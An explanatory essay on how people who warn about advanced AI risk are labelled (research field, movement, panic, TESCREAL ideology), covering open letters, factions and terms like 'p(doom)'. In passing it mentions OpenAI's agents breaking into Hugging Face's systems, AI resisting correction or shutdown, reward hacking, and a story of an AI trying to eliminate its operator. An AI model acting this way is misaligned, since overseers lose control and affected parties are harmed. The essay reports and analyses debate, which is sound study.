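# How concern about advanced AI is described as a movement, and how its urgency is communicated

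## The people who warn about advanced AI and the words used for them

Computer scientists, company executives, philosophers and campaigners have warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction. The warning reached a wide public in 2023, and commentators have since described the people behind it as a research field, a social movement, an ideology, a religion, a panic and a lobby. The right description depends partly on which people are meant, because they hold different jobs, give different estimates of the danger and want different responses to it.

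They fear systems more capable than today's. Many AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for software that can do whatever people can do. Superintelligence goes further and means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Those who warn about advanced AI think such a system might pursue aims nobody intended, and that people might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Many also fear misuse, in which a government, company or terrorist group might use a powerful, obedient system to make weapons or seize power permanently. Either loss of control or misuse could end in an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

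### The public warnings, 2014 to 2026

People have worried about advanced AI since the first computers. In 1949 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that machines able to learn might come to defy their makers. Few people shared this worry until 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might overtake people and what could go wrong if they did. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking soon voiced similar concerns. A 2015 open letter called for research on AI's effects on society, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Both people worried about AI and sceptics could support a call for research, and the signatories included Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who later rated extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid.

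The next appeal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for much more. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers worked on new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm. The letter gives as reasons, in the same paragraph, propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace us.

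The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that only the few firms able to train such large models would have to stop. Research in general could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. Readers had often taken the letter for a demand to stop AI altogether. The institute suggested measuring "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in a training run. Its staff had written the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Everyone else first saw the letter when asked to sign.

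Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures at the launch, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. These counts are a poor measure of how many people believe AI could cause extinction, partly because pranksters added false names when the letter leaked before its release, but mainly because genuine signatories had different reasons for signing. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them among the earliest to sign, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the contributors. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the text. They wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and they worried about misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. One thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.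 The study was coursework by two MIT students, without peer review and with a small, self-selected sample, so its proportions deserve little weight. It is still good evidence that people could sign in support of slowing AI development without believing that AI might kill everyone.

The *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because it could win broader agreement than a letter. The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. In a short preamble, the center explained that experts found it hard to speak about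 the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that each worried expert should know that the others were worried too, and that the others knew it.

Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most prominent, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, although the pause letter's signatories had asked their companies to stop. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons signed too, but Meta's leaders did not. This time the organisers checked each name by email or personal contact.

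The demands became stronger in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the danger since the early 2000s, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with his colleague Nate Soares. The title states their thesis, and they propose an international halt. In the same year the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, people inside the industry also called for a slowdown, most prominently Amodei in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

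### Four groups that outsiders run together

Technical researchers are the oldest part of the field. They work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and on ways to test systems, monitor them and understand how they work internally. Some hold university posts, and many work for AI companies. A researcher can spend a career on these problems without supporting any particular law.

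Some company heads who warn of extinction are building the technology they warn about. Fortune noted that Anthropic began with researchers who broke away from OpenAI. Some staff at these companies share much of the fear but differ on whether to stay. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of pursuing superintelligence without adequate safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then said publicly that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

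The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are policy organisations that coordinate statements, draft proposals and brief officials. The center also does research. Protest groups are smaller and more recent. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds demonstrations for an international pause, while members of Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. A charge that fits one of these groups may not fit the others. For example, an accusation of commercial motive could apply to OpenAI's chief executive, who has a product to sell, but not to the protesters outside.

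Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Bengio does technical research, advised on the pause letter, signed the one-sentence Statement and chaired the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 30 nations and the United Nations commissioned.

### Ethics researchers and accelerationists

The first work cited in the pause letter is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". The four distanced themselves from the letter in a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after co-leading Google's AI ethics team. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were concerned with harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's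 data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that speaking of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. The Future of Life Institute replied the same day that it also found present harms "deeply concerning", and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems.

Such exchanges produced a picture of two opposing camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, dispute this picture as a caricature. In it, ethics researchers care about bias, inequality and labour, see the causes as social and reject the excitement about AI, while safety researchers care about extinction, see a technical problem and believe the excitement. The paper's account of the real disagreement starts with a factual question, how likely it is that anyone will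 build autonomous systems beyond human control. People who think this likely will disagree about urgency and funding with people who think the chance negligible, and each side can easily doubt the other's good faith. The two sides also differ over whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to attend first to those who are worst off now. The caricature hides that both sides distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same regulations.

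Accelerationists oppose much of what both want. They think developers should build AI as fast as possible and see overregulation as the main threat. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero. David Sacks, who became the Trump administration's adviser on AI, voiced the accelerationist view in Washington. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, he said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

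Even three camps are too few to describe the people in this debate. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides them into doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about China and national security. It suggests using vocabulary to tell them apart, since people who speak of "safety" tend to belong to a different faction from those who speak of "ethics" or "security". Vocabulary is a rough guide to the factions, but it fails for individuals. The essay counts Hinton, Bengio and "the A.I. safety people" among the doomsayers and sides with the reformers, yet Schneier himself signed the Statement on AI Risk.

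### "Doomer", "p(doom)" and "AI safety"

In the 2000s, before it was applied to AI, "doomer" meant someone who expected the world's oil to run short and society to collapse as a result. Many of these people were survivalists. Later an online subculture of general pessimists took up the word, which came to suggest fatalism. That connotation fits the AI debate poorly, because someone who campaigns for a treaty or spends ten years on alignment research presumably thinks the catastrophe is avoidable.

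Opponents such as Sacks use the word "doomer" to dismiss people who warn about advanced AI. Journalists use it as shorthand. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review* after the release of GPT-5, uses it throughout, though it acknowledges that many of these people would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. Some accept "doomer" because no other word is as short and clear. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, objects to the word for a subtler reason than rudeness. It argues that a view about AI ought to change with the evidence, but once the view becomes a name for a kind of person, changing it means leaving one's tribe, and everybody else becomes a "not-doomer".

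"P(doom)" now means a person's stated probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(x) is the probability of x. The earliest known use is a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a website for people interested in reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and one of his guesses was that doom sells. The term spread among AI researchers as a dark joke and reached newspapers in 2023.

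Estimates of p(doom) range from Andreessen's zero and LeCun's below 0.01 per cent to above 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 14.4 per cent, a gap that arises when a minority gives very high numbers. Individual estimates are hard to compare because people seldom mean the same event, period or conditions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave about 50 per cent for humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI and about 20 per cent for extinction, and either number could be taken as his p(doom). Hinton's own impression is above 50 per cent, but he lowers it to between 10 and 20 per cent to allow for the opinions of others.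 Some critics conclude that giving a number mainly signals that the speaker belongs among those who have thought about the matter.

The term "AI safety" sounds neutral but has also caused trouble. Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2011, and by 2023 Britain and the United States had both set up an AI Safety Institute. The term can cover any serious harm from AI, but in this debate people often use it only for catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues point out that this narrow use implies a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. Yudkowsky has stopped using the term for the opposite reason. He thinks it now means modest, fundable work on present-day problems. The term "ethics" is also misleading if it excludes concern for future generations, since a duty to them is clearly an ethical idea.

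A listener cannot tell from any of these words what the speaker wants done. Bengio signed the pause letter in spring 2023 and that July put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent. Amodei gave a similar figure in September 2025, a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", but kept running a company that trains some of the most powerful models in existence, and his appeal of 2026 was for a slower pace rather than a halt. Which policy someone supports also depends on whether they think rivals would stop too and what they think the world would lose by waiting. A person can even support a pause while rejecting most of the case for it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter but told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line".

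## Research field, social movement or panic

Social scientists have criteria for when a network of experts counts as an epistemic community, a campaign as a social movement, or a wave of public alarm as a moral panic. All three concepts recur in arguments about people who warn of an AI catastrophe, and one group can fit more than one of them. Climate scientists, for example, form an epistemic community, environmental campaigners form a movement that relies on the scientists' findings, and some people belong to both.

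### A community of experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas gave what became the standard definition of an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and a credible claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. The scientists and strategists whose ideas shaped the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example.

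Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, apply the term to overlapping communities that formed from the early 2000s around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). They examine four places where these communities recruit people and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these connect, they imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. In 2022, grants to many of the organisations involved strengthened these ties. The grants came from the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went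 bankrupt shortly afterwards.

Ahmed and her colleagues use a looser definition than Haas did, requiring shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge but not expertise that outsiders recognise. The field only partly meets Haas's criteria. People in it share a value, since they all think that preventing a catastrophe matters a great deal, but their beliefs about causes vary more. Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Seven accepted, to some degree, the familiar story that an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly disagreed with it. Some respondents were more worried about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. McLean counted only the views that came up in each conversation, so his figures are minimums, and he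 could not get an interview with anyone from Yudkowsky's institute. Everyone he approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the disagreement he found was among people who shared that concern.

The experts also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Alex Turner, one of the nine, cited Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* against reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Bostrom argued that the system would learn to maximise the reward itself and might tamper with it. Turner replied that some systems may learn to do this, but that nothing inherent in the method makes them do so. Hubinger defended the older theoretical work because researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and he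 thought the best work had since become empirical. A young science can reasonably change its methods like this, but for much of its history the field had few experiments that could settle its members' disagreements.

Recognised expertise is the hardest of Haas's criteria to apply. Hinton and Bengio are authorities on how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether people could control a powerful network but much less relevant to how governments, firms and voters would react. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed objects that journalists and officials assume technical experts can speak about social consequences they have not studied. Her objection is fair, though social scientists have no record of predicting AI catastrophes either.

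### What the research literature contains

A subject can also count as a research field because of its publications. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned their philosophical worry into five technical problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward without doing the intended task, and how to supervise systems when people cannot check everything they do. Engineers can work on either of these problems without having an opinion about human extinction.

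For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed papers to find out what AI safety research consists of. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, and narrowed almost 2,800 candidates to 383. The largest of their eight categories dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that are messy or unlike the training data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on systems that might resist correction or rewrite their own code. They conclude that AI safety continues the kind of engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. They think that defining the field by existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk.

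The review's method partly determined this result. The search covered papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in much ordinary work on making classifiers reliable. The review excluded papers that showed no clear safety motive, but it also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people concerned about existential risk publish much of their work. The review therefore shows that a large engineering literature can reasonably be called "AI safety", but not that the people who warn about extinction wrote much of it.

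*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a later study by the same two researchers, included more of those people's work. It compared 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from growing capabilities, while the ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms. Researchers in both groups worried about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. The comparison used only titles and abstracts, so it shows what researchers chose to emphasise but little about the quality of their work.

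The ethics papers came from conference proceedings, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Many safety researchers publish at general AI conferences. Two of McLean's interviewees still wanted more contact with universities, because posting research on forums speeds up the exchange of ideas but usually means less peer review. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, similarly says that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

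Researchers have not agreed on what counts as AI safety. The simplest rule, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *What Is AI Safety?*, includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this rule appealing but at odds with how people in the field often talk. Under it, many of Gebru's colleagues would count as safety researchers, whether or not they accept the label.

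### Allies, identity and an opponent

In 1992 the sociologist Mario Diani compared the main theories of social movements and drew from them a common definition. He defined a social movement as a network of informal ties between people, groups or organisations that share a collective identity and take part in a political or cultural conflict. Diani did not require street protests, and he distinguished a movement from any single organisation within it.

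AI risk advocacy easily meets the criterion of informal ties, because the forums, career programmes and grants that Ahmed and her colleagues describe connect companies, universities and policy groups. Conflict came later. For years many people in the field hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and then persuade whoever built the first AGI to use the solution. Three of McLean's interviewees considered this neglect of the public and government one of the field's mistakes. One of them, Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, suspected that motivated reasoning had led people to decide that the work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. The 2023 pause letter made the conflict public by addressing a demand to all AI laboratories.

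Concern about AI safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but five of McLean's interviewees thought the existence of the three companies was probably a bad thing. The researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. He also saw a case for influencing companies from within, and found it hard to tell whether that works better than outside pressure. Working for these companies does not rule out being in conflict with them, since members of labour movements are also paid by the employers they oppose.

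Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, makes that comparison seriously. He surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 by a much broader group than those who fear extinction, including researchers, engineers, students and other campaigners. In 2018, after some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That year, 50 signatories also boycotted the South Korean university KAIST over a suspected link to autonomous weapons, and KAIST soon declared that it would not work on them. Belfield attributes such successes partly to the scarcity of specialists, whom companies competed for and could not easily do without. He also draws on the literature on epistemic communities, which suggests that experts have most influence when an issue is new and uncertain,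 when they have access to decision-makers, and when officials still treat the matter as technical.

His cases are good evidence that AI workers can organise, but weaker evidence that they could stop the development of advanced AI. Google could give up one military contract and continue the rest of its business, whereas a company that exists to train frontier models would have to give up its main activity. The employees who signed another open letter in July 2026 faced that harder problem. Belfield worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk and knew the community he was writing about from inside. He thought that most of the conditions favouring it would last. He also thought its window of influence might be shrinking, partly because the issue might become more political, but was unlikely to close. The issue has since become political, as Sacks's attacks on "doomers" show.

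Diani's remaining criterion, a shared identity, fits some people much better than others. Eight of McLean's interviewees found the field too insular. Four thought its members deferred too readily to a few leaders, and two complained that jargon, such as "x-risk" for existential risk, puts newcomers off. These are complaints about a group with a strong identity. But most of the people Struckman and Kupiec questioned about the pause letter did not share its apocalyptic fears, and many who do share them reject the name "doomer". *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, criticises a technical community for raising the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. AI risk advocacy since 2023 therefore meets Diani's definition if the term covers only the committed organisations and their active supporters. The tens of thousands who signed one letter are better described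 as potential allies.

### The case for calling it a panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers, police and courts reacted to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts. In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for a moral panic. Concern about the behaviour of some group rises measurably, the public becomes hostile to that group, and people in at least some part of society widely agree that the threat is real. The alarm is also out of proportion to the danger, and it is volatile, erupting suddenly and usually dying down.

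Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, has done the most to apply the word "panic" to AI, and she named 2023 the year of AI panic. She argues that a network of well-funded organisations, with much of its money from donors close to effective altruism, put an extreme idea in the headlines, and that news outlets amplified it because frightening stories attract an audience. She has also pointed out that some campaign groups tested which wordings worked best on the public. Her account is more useful than a general complaint about hype because readers can check her claims about who paid, who spoke and how journalists responded.

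Other critics support parts of it. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of existential risk suits media companies because it is sensational and audiences tend to consider pessimists intelligent and optimists naive. Ahmed told UCLA DataX in an interview that philanthropic money places journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and gave a rough estimate that a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety. These observations help explain how a once marginal view became prominent, but they do not show that it is mistaken. Health charities also pay for publicity and test their messages, which does not make them wrong that smoking causes cancer.

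Some of the five criteria fit reasonably well. Concern rose sharply in 2023, and critics of the AI companies are often hostile to them. But these companies are unusual targets. Cohen's "folk devils" were teenagers with little means of answering back, while Altman and Amodei have signed warnings about their own products. The criterion of agreement fits much less well, because p(doom) estimates vary widely. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for a panic confined to one section of society, though, and the committed advocates would meet that weaker test.

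The alarm fits the volatility of a panic only in part, because it erupted within a few months but has not died down. The 2025 statement against superintelligence drew far more signatures than the pause letter, and new calls for a slowdown followed in 2026. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* offers a different explanation for this persistence, presenting AI safety as a community that keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency. If Ahmed is right, the alarm should continue whatever happens, whereas a typical panic should fade. A critic who accepts both accounts could therefore take either continued or fading alarm as confirmation.

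### Why the word "panic" proves nothing about the risk

A panic differs from a justified alarm because the concern is out of proportion to the danger. In the early 1960s people learned that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Concern rose quickly, the public was angry with the manufacturer, and almost everyone agreed that the danger was real. Nobody calls this a moral panic, because the drug had in fact caused the harm.

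Anyone who calls fear of AI a panic must therefore show that the alarm is greater than the danger warrants, which requires an estimate of the danger. Since the label depends on that estimate, it cannot be evidence of how large the danger is. A critic may have good grounds for a low estimate, such as an argument that nobody can build uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future. Those grounds are then the case against the warnings, and the word "panic" adds nothing to them. A critic without such grounds is assuming that the danger is small.

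Goode and Ben-Yehuda anticipated part of this difficulty and proposed signs of disproportion that do not require a full estimate. Campaigners may exaggerate or invent figures. The public may ignore other problems at least as harmful, or its attention may jump when the problem has not grown. These signs work well for crime, where police and hospitals keep records. For AI, there is no record of past extinctions to check a p(doom) of 20 per cent against. Comparing existential risk with neglected present harms shows disproportion only if the chance of catastrophe is very small, which is the point in dispute. Attention jumped in March 2023, but so did the abilities of publicly available AI when OpenAI released GPT-4 that month. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the concept of moral panic fits nuclear, chemical and environmental dangers poorly for similar reasons.

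The signs are still useful for judging particular claims. Bristow and colleagues record a complaint about a made-up story in which an AI tried to eliminate its operator. Anyone who spread that story as fact was spreading false alarm, whatever the true risk from AI. Cohen later stressed that calling something a moral panic does not mean that nothing happened. People can exaggerate a real danger or underestimate it and stay calm.

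### The objection that there is no single movement

All of these labels assume that there is a group to describe, which some observers doubt. Bristow and colleagues list questions on which people worried about AI disagree: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether a global race is under way, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how much anyone can still steer the technology. Concern about uncontrollable AI also appears on both the political left and right. The three researchers consider this mixture valuable because when opinions split into two opposed blocs, conflict tends to escalate, and the public loses people who can credibly say that the other side has a point.

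*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines the "frames" applied to AI, meaning the ready-made interpretations people use to make sense of something new. The researchers used a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI to find recurring topics. They then discussed those topics with AI professionals, 30 in 2021, before the surge of public interest, and 27 in 2023, after it. Three debates emerged. The debate about method is over whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from massive computation. The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a person. The debate about morality is largely over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

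In this picture, people are divided more by particular ideas than by membership of a camp. An engineer may regard AI as a mere tool and still want to slow down because she distrusts the people who will use it, while a colleague who sees a digital mind in the same system may be eager to build more. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that the camps look so solid because familiar frames make it easier for people to keep up with fast news, explain AI to friends and colleagues, and decide whom to hold responsible. Nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to such frames. The study's data end in 2024, and because it was designed to build a theory rather than test one, it cannot show how many people hold each combination of views.

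A movement can exist despite this diversity, because Diani defines a movement as a network, and most movements contain factions that quarrel. Environmentalism includes people who mainly want to protect birds and others who mainly fear rising seas, a comparison McLean uses to argue that AI safety and AI ethics could cooperate. The diversity is a stronger objection to treating the whole network as having one opinion. Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster is not evidence of what Bengio believes, and a survey of alignment researchers provides little evidence about why somebody joined a protest.

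### What each side gains from the labels

Being called a "research field" helps those who warn about AI, because it implies that officials should listen to them as experts and that universities and funders should support their work on its merits. It also brings obligations, since scientists are supposed to publish their methods and let rivals check them. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community depends heavily on trust and reputation. In response, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes an explicit code that would require researchers to share their work publicly, let others verify it, and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems. A small group with great influence on policy would then have to earn that influence in a way that outsiders could inspect.

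Advocates who speak of a "movement" can claim to represent people, and can ask for volunteers, demonstrations and votes. Elmore and the researcher Richard Ngo both told McLean that the field had put too much weight on brilliant individuals and too little on helping society solve the problem together. But experts often have influence because they appear to stand outside politics. If Belfield is right that they persuade best while a question still looks technical, a scientist who leads a march may gain supporters but lose some of her authority with officials.

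Critics who describe AI safety as a movement or a community draw attention to its funding, recruitment and loyalties, which are proper subjects of study but cannot show whether its arguments are sound. Critics may also call the work on reliability research but not the work on extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of dispute boundary work, in which communities argue over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and the winners gain status, funding and policymakers' attention.

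Ngo thought outsiders had some reason for suspicion. In his interview with McLean, he described AI safety as too inclined to seek power, because people in the field raise large sums, pursue influence in companies and governments, prefer to hire people who already share their worries, and keep some information secret. He thought some of this could be justified, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe may do many of the same things as people who simply want power. For an observer, he said, "it's difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations".

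## The charge that concern about AI is an ideology

The accusation that concern about AI is an ideology goes further than Ngo's doubt about motives. The word can mean any connected set of political ideas, and in that sense nearly everyone has one. But critics of AI safety usually mean a coherent set of beliefs that benefits the people who hold it, and that they hold partly for reasons other than evidence. The germ theory of disease is coherent and benefits doctors, but nobody calls it an ideology, because doctors believe it on the basis of evidence.

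Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres made the best-known version of the charge. Torres is a philosopher who writes about the history of ideas about human extinction and used to belong to the longtermist movement. The two introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

### Seven outlooks and four premises

Torres explained the acronym in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The T stands for transhumanism, the project of using technology to give people far longer lives, greater intelligence or new senses. Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle and treats the next three outlooks as variants of it. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to speed up technological progress until people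 can no longer follow it. Modern cosmists want to merge with machines, settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe.

The other three outlooks are about how to think and what to value. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, the website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists apply similar methods to doing good. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism and can give enormous weight to future people. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would be worth 10^40 lives on average, far more than any possible benefit to the eight billion people alive today.

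Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the 2024 paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes how Gebru and Torres worked. They read what leading figures in the pursuit of AGI had written, used journalists' investigations of projects and funding, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The seven outlooks form one bundle, because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people took part in several.
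2. The bundle descends from the eugenics movement, and eugenic attitudes are still common in it.
3. People who hold these outlooks, and their money, drive the race to build AGI.
4. The hope that AGI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone belong to the same worldview.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI and the effort to prevent an AGI apocalypse both harm people now, and that talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for that harm. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

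### Whether the seven belong together

Bostrom is the best example of the overlap. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres described him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, worked closely with the leading cosmist Ben Goertzel and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. The acronym began as a way to avoid listing such connections each time someone was mentioned.

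A few well-connected people are not evidence that everyone around them holds the same beliefs. Torres's article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of its seven ideologies. Under the looser definition, an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and donates malaria nets would qualify. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met a cosmist.

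The main reply to Torres is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the outlooks accepts them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. But Brennan also thinks the label captures assumptions that people in Silicon Valley who argue about AI often share and outsiders find strange, for instance that human minds are nothing special and that intelligence should spread to the stars. In the same way, American Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and equal laws. The first premise therefore holds for a network of people and the background to their debates, but it can't be used to infer what any one of them believes.

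### The descent from eugenics

Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. In the second wave, advances in genetic engineering and biotechnology made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, connects the two waves. Gebru had expected an indirect influence and was surprised to find what she considered a direct link.

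The history is sound for transhumanism, whose modern version of eugenics is already called "liberal eugenics", Torres notes, because it is supposed to leave the choice to individuals. Torres doubts that it would stay voluntary in practice. Descent from eugenics is harder to establish for the rest of the bundle. Effective altruism owes at least as much to the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about famine relief. Torres answers that Singer also defended infanticide for some disabled newborns, which Torres sees as part of the same pattern of discrimination. The fear of AI has other sources too, since Wiener gave his warning in 1949, decades before an organised transhumanist movement existed.

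Torres offers several examples to support the claim that eugenic attitudes persist. In the 1990s Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list. He has apologised, but Torres thinks he never withdrew the email's claim about race and intelligence. Several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ many scholars reject as racist. One former effective altruist reported in Vox that leaders had tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120. These cases are good reasons to ask how the communities treat people, but they cannot show how common the attitudes are, because Torres went looking for such cases and collected the worst ones.

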